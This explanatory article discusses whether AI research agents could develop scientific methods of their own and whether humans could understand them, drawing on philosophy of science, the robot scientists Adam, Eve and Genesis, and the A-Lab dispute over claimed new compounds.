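# Could AI systems develop their own scientific methods, and could humans understand the results?

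## What it would take for AI systems to have a scientific method of their own

A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a research goal over many steps with tools such as code, databases or laboratory robots. As of late 2026, research agents choose questions, run experiments, write papers, review each other's papers and produce proofs that a computer can check. They do nearly all of this the way human scientists do, because people designed them and they learned from human writing. It is still an open question whether groups of agents could develop methods of their own, and whether people could understand the results. Philosophers of science and at least one science fiction writer took up this question well before language models could hold a conversation.

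### Methods, and what would make one the machines' own

A scientific method is the set of rules by which a community chooses experiments, records them, checks claims and decides what to accept. These rules vary by field and are more specific than the textbook recipe of observing, guessing and testing. Particle physicists don't claim a discovery until chance alone would produce a signal at least as strong only about once in 3.5 million tries. Leading medical journals reject clinical trials that weren't registered before patients were enrolled. Communities adopted such rules, often after something had gone wrong, rather than deducing them from first principles. A standardised method is one that many separate laboratories follow, and its main benefit is that strangers can check the work and build on it.

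Such rules apply at different stages of scientific work. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) use an older division of that work into generation (how scientists come up with ideas), pursuit (how they decide which ideas to work on) and acceptance (how an idea becomes established knowledge). They suspect that AI will matter most for pursuit, because the resources needed to test an idea have always strongly influenced which ideas get tested.

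The claim that AI systems have a method "of their own" can mean quite different things. If a laboratory robot picks its next experiment with a formula that its designers wrote, the method belongs to the designers, even if the robot works faster than any person. If the system can rewrite the formula and keeps the rewrites that improve results, it has changed a rule, although a person probably still decided what counts as an improvement. A much stronger claim would be that many agents, working together, settled on rules that no person wrote or selected, such as a convention for reporting failures or a threshold for accepting one another's claims.

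The strong claim is hard to establish because language models are trained on an enormous number of human papers, so a norm that seems to arise spontaneously among agents may have been learned from those papers. Evidence for a new method would have to include a rule without an obvious human precedent, or at least a case where agents dropped a human rule and did better without it. Rules can also change without any human or AI choosing to change them. Ting and colleagues point out that the criteria for a worthwhile project are mostly tacit, and worry that these criteria will drift towards whatever AI makes easy.

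### Experiment, formal records and memory

For agents to share a method they would seem to need three things at once: automated experiment, formalisation and shared memory.

Automated experiments let an AI system test its hypotheses against the world. In a closed loop, the system proposes a hypothesis, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one without waiting for a person. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, divide this cycle into observation, hypothesis generation, experiment, evaluation, and the integration of the result, positive or negative, into existing knowledge. They argue that a system that never measures anything ends up reasoning about its own output, and they compare this with model collapse, in which language models get worse when trained repeatedly on text that language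 models wrote.

Formalisation means writing a claim, an experiment or a proof in a language exact enough for a computer to process or check. A chemist knows roughly what "warm gently" means, but a robot needs a temperature, a rate and a stopping rule. Zenil and colleagues expect experiments to become easier to reproduce once instructions, actions and outcomes are written in a single formal language that machines can execute. They cite LabCode, a language for laboratory protocols from the Japanese "Robotic Biology" project, as an early attempt.

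Shared memory is a store of results, failures, data or procedures that several agents can read and add to. When one agent records a failed experiment, the others can avoid repeating it.

Robotic experiments, formal records and a shared store of results each depend on the other two. If robots pool their results without formal records, other agents have to guess the exact conditions of each experiment, so when a repeat fails, nobody can tell whether the claim was wrong or the conditions were different. Formal records in a shared store with no experiments behind them are consistent, but nothing can correct them, except in mathematics, where a proof checker takes the place of measurement. Robots that keep excellent formal records but have no shared store amount to one careful laboratory whose habits don't spread to others.

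Even with all three parts in place, however, the agents might share little more than a file format. A method also includes rules for how much evidence is enough, what happens when two results conflict, and who may overrule whom. Designers can write those rules in, or agents might arrive at them, but the infrastructure alone does not produce them. Zenil and colleagues also note that molecular biology has mature formal vocabularies, such as the Gene Ontology, while other fields have far less, and that curating databases by hand is infeasible for most of those other fields. If machines do develop a common method, it seems more likely to emerge field by field than all at once.

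### Hybrid science and automated science

The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished two scenarios for computers in science. In the "hybrid scenario", people hand parts of the scientific process to computers but remain in charge. In the "automated scenario", computers take over science completely. Boesch (2025), in *More-than-human science*, an essay for general readers, treats both as steps in a long development that began with microscopes and thermometers. Human mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did the calculations for the first American space flights. Less than a decade later, computers did most of the calculations for the Moon missions, but people still chose to go to the Moon. In the automated scenario, computers would also choose what to investigate. Boesch thinks they might take up questions that human scientists have no motive to ask, and might learn things that human brains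 cannot take in.

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) reconstructs Humphreys's argument that the hybrid arrangement might not last. In hybrid science, people translate what the computer did into the concepts of their own field and judge it by that field's standards. Deep neural networks are hard to translate this way because they construct their own internal representations, and no designer knows what those representations stand for. Humphreys calls this obstacle essential epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if, given the kind of mind that person has, they cannot know every element of the process that bears on the knowledge it yields.

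Ratti thinks this view is too pessimistic and proposes two conditions for human control over a piece of science. "Tracking" holds when the procedure meets the standards that the relevant scientists accept. "Tracing" holds when at least one scientist can explain in the field's own terms how the outcome came about. The polymerase chain reaction, a routine way to copy DNA, meets both conditions, since biologists can compare each step with current benchmarks and explain the result. An image classifier that detects cancer from non-medical information accidentally present in the scans fails the tracking condition, even if it scores well. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, so control can be partial, and Ratti argues that scientists keep some control over parts of machine-learning research that Humphreys neglected. This argument is most convincing where people still choose the question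 and the data. It applies only partly to research agents, which make some of those choices themselves.

### Chiang's story and Carter's legibility problem

*Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a one-page science-fiction story in *Nature*, describes something close to the end point of this development. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no report of original research for 25 years. The greater minds in the story are "metahumans", people altered by gene therapy before birth, rather than computers. They share findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive, and human journals print second-hand translations that baffle even the best readers. Human scientists now work on interpreting metahuman science. Some decipher the translated papers, some take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and some watch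 metahuman laboratories from a distance.

The fictional editor defends all this as real science on the grounds that experiments have confirmed one of the decipherments, and that humans may notice applications that metahumans overlook because their concerns differ. The story isn't evidence about AI, but it describes precisely how people come to be shut out. The metahumans keep no secrets, but they publish more and more in a medium that others cannot read.

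In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) gives that name to the risk that scientific knowledge from AI systems becomes incompatible with human understanding. Legibility is the degree to which people can read, interpret and act on a result. Carter distinguishes it from the effort to see what goes on inside neural networks, because someone could see everything inside a network and still not understand its output.

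Carter mainly compares AI for science with chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but for some years afterwards people and machines played best together. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in under four hours and outplayed everyone. After that, in Carter's account, a human partner added nothing. Players now trust engine moves that they cannot explain. Carter thinks science is entering a similar period, in which people and machines work best together, and that it will not last long.

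Zenil and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from chess, writing that the strongest "freestyle" teams today still combine people and machines. The two accounts of present-day chess cannot both be right, but the disagreement may matter less than it appears to, because chess differs from science in two ways that affect either lesson. Carter identifies the first: an engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific intelligence could change the concepts with which people describe the world. The second is that a chess game ends in a result that nobody disputes, so a player can judge an engine by its results and trust it without understanding it. Scientific results can be checked only by science's own methods, and AI systems might change those methods.

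Carter expects the problem to grow once agents form research communities. He or she cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where users registered more than 2.5 million agents and some stopped using English. Carter concedes that Moltbook is a long way from science. The example suggests that agents can drift from human language when nothing holds them to it, but it is unclear whether a research community would do the same. Carter proposes building a "translation layer" between human and machine science, and systems dedicated to explaining findings. Carter also draws on Boesch's view that human curiosity can't be eradicated, so people would continue a parallel science of their own even if machines did it better.

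### Graded autonomy

The review by Zenil and colleagues is mainly about how much control to hand over to machines. In a 2023 preprint with the same title, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues suggested that scientists guide a closed-loop system at first and then let it explore further on its own. The 2026 version argues for graded autonomy, in which machines act independently where data are plentiful and risks are low, and people oversee interpretation elsewhere. In this view, materials science could approach full automation, while medicine and the social sciences would still depend on human judgement. Zenil and colleagues also distinguish the small cycles of hypothesis and test from the larger cycle in which a whole field decides what it wants to know. Small cycles have clearer goals and are easier to automate, so one workable division is for machines to run the small cycles and people the large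 one.

They express the trade-off as a sum. The time a mixed team needs for one turn of the research cycle is human time, plus machine time, plus interaction time, which is the hours people spend reading, questioning and correcting what the machine produced. The team saves time if the total is smaller than what either side would need alone. The human and machine times in the sum must therefore be shares of a divided job, since a sum of positive times is always larger than each of its terms. Suppose a machine alone would take ten days. A team in which the machine works for eight days and people for one is faster than the machine alone only if interaction takes less than a day.

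Keeping people in the loop does not guarantee better results, either. Zenil and colleagues cite a study of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, in which AI assistance helped some and made others worse. In an experiment on reading mammograms, the accuracy of experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45.5% when the AI system gave them wrong suggestions. These findings concern diagnosis, and research may differ, but they count against the assumption that human approval at the end of the process is an effective check. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), Hector Zenil said people may have to choose between limiting discovery to what humans can comprehend and letting machines pursue science that people cannot fully understand.

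### Checking, using and understanding

Much of the argument about machine science is easier to follow if we distinguish between verifying a result, using it and understanding it. Verifying a claim means establishing that it is correct, by rerunning an experiment, measuring again or having a computer check a proof. This is possible even if no one knows why the claim holds. Using a result means acting on it, for example by prescribing a drug or building a device. Understanding a theory or design means being able to see what follows from it, and to apply it to new cases, without doing the full calculation.

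That account of understanding comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose paper *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* circulated in 2003 and appeared in print in 2005. They wanted a standard that fits what scientists actually do. They treated understanding as an ability, whereas earlier philosophers had often dismissed it as a mere feeling. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as flying molecules can tell at once that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

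*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the test for intelligibility in ways that matter for judging AI. Scientists who pass the test find the theory intelligible, but those who fail may still grasp it in some other way. The test suits quantitative theories, and other fields may need other tests. Passing also depends on skills and background knowledge, so a claim that nobody understands a theory is always about particular people at a particular time. To understand a phenomenon, scientists also need an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and is free of contradiction. They therefore have to do some checking to reach understanding, though they can check a result they don't understand.

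In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference between prediction and understanding with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. The oracle would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how its predictions come about. In a smaller example, a machine finds the best battery material ever made, but chemists learn very little from it because they cannot apply the principle to any other material.

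The criterion has practical uses too. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recall that physicists usually needed weeks to work out why a computer-designed quantum experiment worked. Mario Krenn's group then built an algorithm, Theseus, with de Regt's criterion in mind. It represents optical experiments as graphs and reduces each solution to its essentials. The physicists immediately saw the underlying structure in one of its solutions and extended it to more complex quantum states. The form of a machine's result can therefore decide whether people understand it, at least in fields that suit such diagrams. The criterion is harder to apply to the machines themselves, because computers work by exact calculation. Krenn and Champion recast it as a test of teaching, related to Turing's test for machine intelligence, and admit that their test cannot work on a large scale.

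Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, yet, as Carter notes, researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Carter also stresses its history, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. People could follow every stage of the testing without understanding the mechanism. This is in tension with Carter's own claim that discoveries nobody can interpret cannot be deployed. Doctors needed evidence they could understand about the drug's benefits, doses and harms, but they managed without a full explanation of how it works. A drug developed by an AI system could presumably reach patients in the same way, provided that people could understand the trials.

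Other combinations occur. A computer can check every step of a proof that no mathematician yet understands, and computers have designed gravitational-wave detectors that physicists could not at first explain. To say how far a particular system has moved towards a method of its own, and what that means for people, one has to ask about several things separately:

- Who set the rules? Designers may have fixed how the system chooses experiments and what it accepts, or the system may have changed some of those rules, or agents may have arrived at them together. The answer can differ from rule to rule within one system.
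- In what form is the work recorded? Ordinary prose, a formal language and the internal numbers of a neural network differ greatly in who can read them, and in whether anyone else can repeat the work exactly.
- Who checks the work, and how? A repeated measurement, a proof checker and a second language model's opinion are very different kinds of check. Zenil and colleagues warn that if one system both proposes a hypothesis and judges its success, the distinction between theory and experiment may collapse. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises a further difficulty: scientists rely on one another's word because a colleague can take responsibility for a claim, and it is unclear who does so when the colleague is a machine.
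- What can people do with the result? They may be able to confirm it, put it to use, teach it or extend it to cases that the machine never considered. Only the last of these comes close to what de Regt and Dieks meant by understanding.

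## The robot scientist Adam: experiments recorded in formal logic

Adam was a robotic laboratory that the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built at Aberystwyth University in Wales. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls it the first machine to make new scientific discoveries by repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. The group published the rules Adam used to choose and judge its experiments, along with a record of the whole investigation in formal logic, so outsiders can see which parts of the method came from the machine and which from people.

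King described two stages of the work in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). In 2004 his group reported in *Nature* that machines could form hypotheses, choose experiments and analyse results. People still had to connect some of these steps, and the system only rediscovered known facts. Adam, which the group reported in *Science* in 2009, ran the full cycle and produced new findings about yeast.

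### Working out a gene's function from growth

Both systems studied baker's yeast, whose cells resemble human cells but are simpler. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and biologists keep collections of strains that each lack one of them. Many genes encode enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. If gene G encodes enzyme E, deleting G should slow or stop growth, and adding the product of E's reaction should restore growth.

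Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example. Let G be the gene YPR060C, and let E be the enzyme that turns a molecule called chorismate into another called prephenate. Yeast uses prephenate to make two amino acids, phenylalanine and tyrosine, and it needs both. The strain without G behaves as follows:

| Nutrient added to the basic medium | Result | Inference |
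|---|---|---|
| None | No growth | The strain cannot make something it needs, as the hypothesis predicts |
| Chorismate, the starting material of E | No growth | The missing step comes after chorismate |
| Prephenate, the product of E | Growth | The missing step comes before prephenate, so it is the step that E carries out |
| Phenylpyruvate, which leads only to phenylalanine | No growth | The strain still lacks tyrosine, so the missing step comes before the two branches divide |

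Other outcomes would have counted against the hypothesis. If the strain had grown on the basic medium, either G would not encode E or another gene could do the same job. If chorismate had restored growth, the missing step would be earlier in the chain. If prephenate had failed to restore growth, the missing step would be later, or the deletion would also have damaged something else.

*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) sets out in logical form the two kinds of inference the systems used. Deduction derives a prediction about growth from a hypothesis. Abduction starts from an observed failure to grow and infers a missing reaction that would explain it. Something else might explain the same failure, so the system has to test each abduced explanation.

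### Choosing the next experiment by price and information

The 2004 system worked on the reactions by which yeast makes three amino acids. It had a correct model of the reactions, but the model did not specify which gene encoded which enzyme. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight deletion strains and nine nutrients, the most expensive of which cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest. Adding the nutrients to each strain one or two at a time gave 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the group allowed the system five rounds, or about ten days.

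The system therefore needed a rule for choosing. It gave each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a price, and looked for the cheapest expected route to a single surviving hypothesis. Computing the best route exactly becomes impractical as the options multiply, so the system used an approximation:

expected cost = C + p × m × J(growth) + (1 − p) × m × J(no growth)

C is the price of the experiment being considered. The probability of growth, p, is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict growth. The average price of the remaining experiments is m. J estimates how many more experiments the system would need after each outcome. To calculate J, the system rounds −log₂ q up to a whole number for each surviving hypothesis, where q is that hypothesis's probability, and then averages these numbers, weighted by q. J is 1 when two equally likely hypotheses remain and 2 when four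 remain.

Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses and later experiments cost £10 on average. Experiment A costs £5 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. It has a one in four chance of identifying the correct hypothesis, and otherwise J is 2, so the expected cost is 5 + ¾ × 10 × 2, or £20. Experiment B costs £8 and splits the hypotheses two and two. Either result leaves one more experiment to run, so the expected cost is 8 + 10, or £18. The rule picks B, although A is cheaper to run.

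In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (*Nature*, 2004), King's group reported that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. They also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, the best of whom needed about as many rounds as the robot.

The test was small, and its answer was already known. For five of the eight genes, even a perfect run of any strategy would have left more than one candidate enzyme, because the nutrients that might have distinguished them weren't available. Technicians still carried the plates to and from the incubators.

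### Adam's cycle

Adam's freezer, incubators, robot arms and liquid-handling machines filled a space about the size of a small office cubicle. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting about four days. It studied "locally orphan" enzymes, which must exist in yeast although nobody had identified the genes that encode them.

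Adam started from a model of yeast metabolism written in Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical statements. The model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells consume and produce. It predicted growth if a path of reactions led from the nutrients in the medium to everything the cell needed.

The 2004 system had generated hypotheses by logic alone, which was too slow for a model of this size. The group's *Supporting Online Material* describes the method that replaced this. Adam listed the orphan reactions in its model and worked out which mattered for growth. It then searched a public database for genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for sequences similar to those genes. Similar sequences suggest a common ancestor, and the ancestor's function may have survived in both descendants.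 For an enzyme called 2-aminoadipate transaminase, the database contained one suitable gene, from the brown rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, which gave Adam three hypotheses.

For each hypothesis, Adam used the model to find metabolites within two reactions of the enzyme and checked which were in stock. It grew the deletion strain and the normal strain, each with and without the metabolite. A 96-well plate held 24 copies of each of the four combinations, arranged so that a well's position could not bias the comparison. The design was fixed and did not use the price calculation of 2004. King's popular article in Scientific American, *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, presents weighing price against probability as a central part of Adam, but the group's supplement gives cost results only for Adam's repeat of the 2004 task. Adam did slightly better on that task than the original system.

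Adam measured the growth of yeast because it could not observe genes or enzymes. It recorded how much light passed through each culture, which becomes cloudier as the yeast multiplies. Software turned the readings into growth curves and extracted features such as the maximum growth rate and the delay before growth began.

Finally, Adam used statistics to decide whether the results supported its hypothesis. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose deletion stops growth, so Adam had to look for small differences. It trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to distinguish the deletion strain's response to a metabolite from the normal strain's. If the forest did clearly better than it would with randomly shuffled labels, Adam counted the result as support. For the gene YER152C, the best accuracy was 74%, and two of the three metabolites gave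 at least 70%. Shuffled labels would do as well only about 3% of the time, and Adam recorded the hypothesis as confirmed. Finding no difference would not have refuted the hypothesis, because another gene might have made up for the missing one.

### Twelve new results and one probable mistake

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, using 6,657,024 readings that formed 26,495 growth curves. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed the conventional significance threshold, meaning that so clear a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Six others already had good support in the literature. Their enzymes had looked like orphans only because Adam's database was incomplete, so they served as an unplanned test of the method. Of the remaining two, one fell short of the threshold and one was probably wrong. In Scientific American, King instead counted seven results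 as already known.

The group then checked the three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase by hand, purifying the protein that each gene encodes and measuring its activity directly. All three worked as Adam had predicted. The group also saw why the genes had been hard to find. Yeast survives the loss of either YGL202W or YJL060W but dies if it loses both, so each gene can apparently compensate for the loss of the other.

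This is good evidence for those three genes, but one of them was already known, so direct measurement confirmed only two of the twelve new results. The other ten rest on Adam's growth experiments. Two years after publication, King wrote that nobody had reported a mistake and that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce the results.

The probable mistake concerned a gene called BCY1. Adam predicted that it encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, and all 11 metabolites it tested affected the deletion strain as predicted. Statistically, this was among Adam's strongest results. But other experiments had shown that BCY1 encodes part of a protein that regulates many enzymes, which may be enough to explain the changes in growth. Adam's model did not include regulation, so it could not represent this explanation, and more repetitions would only have made the same conclusion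 seem more certain. The *Supporting Online Material* leaves open the possibility that the gene does both jobs.

### An investigation written as a tree

Because a computer had planned every experiment, the group could record the investigation far more completely than people usually do. They wrote the record in Datalog, a simple logical language. One kind of hypothesis links a gene to an enzyme. For example, encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25') means that the gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme with catalogue number 1.1.1.25. From such a hypothesis and the model, Adam derived a second kind of statement, such as that adding compound C00108 affects the growth of the strain without that gene.

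The record of Adam's research is a 366-megabyte tree of more than 10,000 research units, arranged in ten levels. One path starts at the investigation into whether science can be automated, then narrows to the study of orphan enzymes, to 2-aminoadipate transaminase, and to the gene YER152C. It continues through a cycle of experiments and a trial of the nutrient lysine to a single replicate, which has 298 readings of growth and 51 readings from before the growth stage. A reader who doubts the conclusion about YER152C can follow this path to the readings behind it.

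The terms in the tree come from an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. In 2006 Larisa Soldatova and King published EXPO, an ontology for scientific experiments in general. The group adapted it for Adam as LABORS and wrote another ontology, EXACT, for the actions people and machines perform in laboratories. In 2008 they joined a consortium developing OBI, a shared standard for biomedical investigations, and aligned the general parts of LABORS with it. The terms specific to automated research stayed in LABORS.

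People wrote and maintained all of this. The list of contributions in Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* credits the ontology to Amanda Clare, Soldatova and Maria Liakata, and "automated experimentation" to Adam. In May 2010 the group changed the relation that links the parts of the tree from "has proposition" to "has part".

With a machine-readable record, unlike an ordinary paper, a program could retrieve every test in which a given strain received lysine, recalculate Adam's conclusions with a stricter threshold, or look for experiments that nobody has run. Such a record also avoids the vagueness of written protocols. *Automating Science*, by King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, cites a routine instruction to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight at 30 C", which leaves out how fast to shake, in what pattern and for how many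 hours.

The group tested whether Adam's data could be reused by applying it to a question the experiments were not designed to answer. They compared the maximum growth rates of the deletion strains with that of normal yeast. A few strains grew much more slowly, but most grew slightly faster, which casts doubt on the common assumption that normal yeast has evolved to grow as fast as possible. This shows that the record was useful to the people who made it, but a standardised method also has to work for other researchers. They faced at least one obstacle, because the software that controlled Adam's robots was the manufacturer's and closed source.

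### Objections to calling Adam a scientist

Some critics preferred to call Adam a laboratory assistant. Sparkes and colleagues agreed that Adam did not work independently, but pointed out that assistants don't usually form hypotheses or decide how to test them. They conceded that robot scientists were not yet cost-effective compared with people. Adam's hardware and software broke down often enough that a technician had to stay nearby.

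A deeper objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". On this view, Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the model, the database and the form of hypothesis that people gave it. King and colleagues admit that the argument "has real teeth", because Adam and its successor, Eve, were far from seeking out their own problems. They answer that Adam learned from the physical world, so its conclusions did not follow from its programming alone. In Scientific American, King adds Alan Turing's comparison with teachers, who do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

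King's answer shows that the results were new, because nobody could have deduced from the model whether deleting YER152C changes how yeast responds to lysine. His answer is less convincing on the limits of the search. Every hypothesis was that some gene encodes some enzyme, and BCY1 shows what happens when the correct explanation may be of another kind. People had also decided much of the method in advance. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

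In an essay for the OECD, King and Zenil acknowledge that even the most automated systems usually receive a hypothesis to test and cannot define their own hypothesis space. They also rank automation in science from Level Zero to Level Five and place robot scientists at Level Four, where a system generates and explores hypotheses from information that people supply. These claims are consistent only if a system can explore a hypothesis space without defining it, as Adam did when it explored a space that people had defined.

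King calls Adam's discoveries modest but not trivial, because identifying the three transaminase genes may solve a 50-year-old puzzle. His group answers the complaint that robot scientists cannot do revolutionary science by saying that very few human scientists do it either. This is a fair defence of calling the robots scientists, but it doesn't address whether machines could develop their own scientific method. The group also observes that journals accepted Adam's data mainly because credible human scientists vouched for them.

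### Eve and Genesis

The group installed Eve, their second robot scientist, in early 2009 to search for drugs. In the design Sparkes and colleagues describe, Eve screens a library of compounds against a biological target until it has enough promising ones, then retests those. It then learns which molecular features are associated with activity and uses them to choose the next compounds. According to Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) in *Genesis*, Eve's most significant discovery is that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of toothpaste, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need, including drug-resistant forms of the enzyme.

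King regards Adam as the precursor of AI scientists and Eve as the precursor of self-driving laboratories, which use each batch of results to choose the next experiments. In the Robohub interview, he said Eve optimises a process rather than doing pure science, and that most automated systems today do the same.

Genesis, the newest system, returns to testing hypotheses, on a much larger scale than Adam. It is meant to improve models of the yeast cell with thousands of interacting parts, and is designed to have 1,000 small computer-controlled growth chambers and run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. In 2024 twelve chambers were working, and one of Genesis's programs had already proposed 2,094 distinct hypotheses for improving a model of yeast metabolism. In April 2026 King said that the group was still trying to scale up the experiments and that funders tend to prefer practical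 work on human cells.

Tiukova and colleagues also extend the formal record with Genesis-DB, a database where software agents can look up past experiments and store new hypotheses with the procedures for testing them. The RIMBO ontology describes each change to a model and the reason for it. Their plans include an agent for every known gene, protein and small molecule in yeast, and a "virtual Research Agency" to divide resources among them. The agents would form a small research community with shared records, although its human designers would have created its institutions.

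Genesis may also be harder for people to understand than Adam. A biologist can immediately understand the claim that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme, but Tiukova and colleagues describe models of whole cells as beyond human intuitive understanding. With RIMBO, a person could read the reason for any one of hundreds of thousands of revisions but might still have to run the revised model to see what it implies.

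It is unclear whether such systems could also extend the vocabulary of their records. In 2024, Tiukova and colleagues, including King, wrote that large language models solve the problem of "predicate invention", or creating new terms for a logical language. But in his 2026 retrospective, King lists as unresolved how a machine can transform its own language and invent concepts its designers did not specify. He also says that the separate parts of science can already be automated and that the main difficulty now is integrating them.

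## Autonomous laboratories: the A-Lab dispute and an experiment on diamond spins

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes solid inorganic compounds. Like Adam, which worked on yeast, it joins planning, robotics and data analysis in one closed loop. In November 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Outside chemists replied that none of them was new, and the journal later published a correction. The critics agreed that the robots could mix, bake and measure powders without help, but disputed which compounds the robots had made.

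### Recipes, robots and X-ray patterns

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted compounds with calculated energies. A compound should be stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy. The group kept compounds marked "theoretical" in the database, meaning they were not in the main catalogue of measured crystal structures. They then removed any that would react with air and chose targets whose starting powders were easy to obtain.

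For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures looked for similar known compounds and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

If the target made up no more than half of the product, an algorithm called ARROWS3 planned further attempts. It assumes that solids tend to react two at a time, and that a synthesis stalls when the intermediate compounds leave too little energy to drive the last step. For one calcium iron phosphate, it avoided two intermediates that left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and found a route that left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%. The laboratory also kept a database of the 88 reactions observed in its experiments, which let it skip recipes whose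 outcome it could infer. Still, 30 of the 36 successes in the corrected count came from the recipes modelled on published ones.

The last step was to identify the product. X-rays scattered by a crystal form peaks at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern helps identify the crystal, although different crystals can have nearly the same pattern. A neural network trained on simulated patterns proposed which compounds the powder contained. Another program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The resulting estimate of the yield determined whether the A-Lab stopped or tried another recipe.

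### Were the compounds new?

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the 41 compounds, plus two that the A-Lab group had obtained with human help. Their main objection concerned disorder, in which two or more elements share the same positions in a crystal at random instead of each having its own. Disorder is hard to calculate, and the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. Many of the A-Lab's targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form, and making one would be a discovery only if the product was actually ordered. Leeman and colleagues concluded that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably the known disordered compounds.

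X-rays could not always show whether a product was ordered or disordered. One target contained tin and antimony, neighbours in the periodic table that scatter X-rays almost equally, so its ordered and disordered forms have nearly identical patterns. Chemists had described the disordered form in the 1980s. In other cases the X-ray pattern was evidence against the claim. The predicted form of a magnesium nickel oxide should produce a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no peak there. The A-Lab group had fitted that pattern with a disordered structure and still recorded a success.

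Of the 36 samples the group had rated as full successes, Leeman and colleagues found that 24 showed no evidence of the predicted ordering and 18 had fits too poor to rely on. Eight had a fitted structure that differed from the predicted one, and three compounds were already in the catalogue. Some samples had more than one of these faults. Chemistry World (2024) quotes one of the critics, Robert Palgrave of University College London, describing the automated refinement as "completely novice human level".

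The critics also objected that the A-Lab looked for evidence of the target without checking whether known compounds, alone or mixed, could explain the pattern equally well.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the quality of the analysis, but it doesn't answer the objection about novelty, because a compound that chemists made in the 1980s isn't new.

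The correction came in 2026, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of the field. Szymanski and colleagues, in their *Author Correction*, explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, which makes 36 out of 57 targets. (These are not the same 36 that the critics examined.)

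The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success, and mentions earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. Both sides can therefore be right about many of the compounds, because the A-Lab made its targets by the paper's definition and the results were already known. The two sides still disagree about the samples whose fits the critics considered meaningless.

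The A-Lab's loop failed at the step of identifying compounds from their X-ray patterns. The system measured quickly, but its software too readily matched the patterns to the target compound. The search stopped once the estimated yield passed 50%, so a wrong identification would end work on that target and count as a success. Adam made a similar mistake with the gene BCY1, where its model left out the right kind of explanation. In the A-Lab's case, people shared the blame because they had chosen a database label as the test of novelty and had decided what counted as success.

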